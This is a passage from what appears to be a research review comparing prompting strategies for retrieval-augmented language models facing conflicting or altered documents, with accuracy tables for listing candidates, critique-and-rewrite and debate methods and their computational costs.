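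*X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) presents a related method for handling conflicts between Chinese and English documents. The method also reads each document separately, but groups the answers by fixed rules. It beat single prompts on its original test set, where the texts were so regular that simple rules alone could extract every answer. When the researchers made the wording more natural, the method extracted answers less reliably and did worse than single prompts.

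### Listing or rethinking?

No one seems to have published a direct comparison between listing candidates and revising a given answer when some of the documents are false. In the closest study, *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested several prompts with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2,250 questions with altered documents.

Their own method makes the model write down two answers, the one the document implies and the one the model would give from memory. If these conflict, the model identifies the claim responsible, judges whether it fits established facts, and then answers. This is close to listing candidate answers, with exactly two candidates. A "reflection" prompt asked the model to assess the evidence, and a conflict-aware prompt told it to override the document when it contradicted established facts. The table gives accuracy overall and for two of the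 four kinds of alteration.

| Prompt | All questions (%) | Names swapped (%) | Distracting evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.0 | 58.4 | 68.8 |
| Chain of thought | 63.7 | 62.0 | 68.1 |
| Reflection | 67.0 | 69.5 | 67.5 |
| Conflict-aware | 73.5 | 79.3 | 69.2 |
| Two answers, then resolve | 78.1 | 88.0 | 69.9 |

Writing out both answers beat reflection by 11 points overall, and by more than 18 when the alteration was a swapped name. All the prompts performed about equally with distracting evidence. However, the reflection prompt worked in a single pass, so the model never had to revise an answer it had already given. Writing out both answers may also have done better partly because it let the model consult its memory, which XoT's first stage does not allow.

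The results also call for caution because Gemini both wrote the altered documents and answered the questions, and the gains were smaller with other models. On three Claude models, the two-answer method beat the standard prompt by 2.2 to 4.6 points, while chain-of-thought prompting made all three perform worse.

Training a model to reflect does not clearly solve the problem either. *ConflictRAG* (2026) tested Self-RAG, which is trained to criticise the passages it retrieves. Self-RAG scored 47.8% on questions with conflicting evidence, compared with 49.2% for ordinary retrieval. The paper suggests that Self-RAG discarded too much of the contradictory evidence, but the 1.4-point gap is too small to show that reflection did harm.

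The methods also differ in how much computation they need. XoT needs two requests to the model, and the second can use the short explanations without the full documents. One round of critique and rewrite takes three requests. A debate with n documents and T rounds takes up to (n + 1) × T requests, or about 20 for a typical RAMDocs question and 33 for Korn's ten passages.

| | Listing and explaining | Critique and rewrite | Debate with one agent per document |
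|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | No answer chosen | One answer, possibly already wrong | One answer from each document |
| Requests to the model | 2 for XoT | 3 for one round | About 20 on RAMDocs |
| Typical failure | A good case for a wrong answer | Keeping an error or spoiling a right answer | No clear answer, or a misread document |
| Evidence with false documents | Mixed for XoT | Indirect, from false peers and planted reasoning | Good in the original tests, poor in a later rebuild |

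For conflicting documents, listing looks like the best of these methods to try first. It takes less computation than either alternative and doesn't depend on the model detecting that its first answer was wrong. Rethinking makes more sense when the model can check its answer or when another search can bring in new evidence.

Zhao and colleagues mention iterative refinement and rethinking as possible additions to XoT, but leave them for future work. A second look would fit most naturally after the model has chosen. Even if it had picked Los Angeles, it would still have the case for New York City in its context, whereas a model asked whether it is sure usually has no such case to reconsider. But a model like GPT-4o, which seemed to choose between ConflictQA's sources only slightly better than chance, would have no new evidence to help it choose better. A fair test would need to count the right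 answers this extra step made wrong as well as the wrong ones it corrected.
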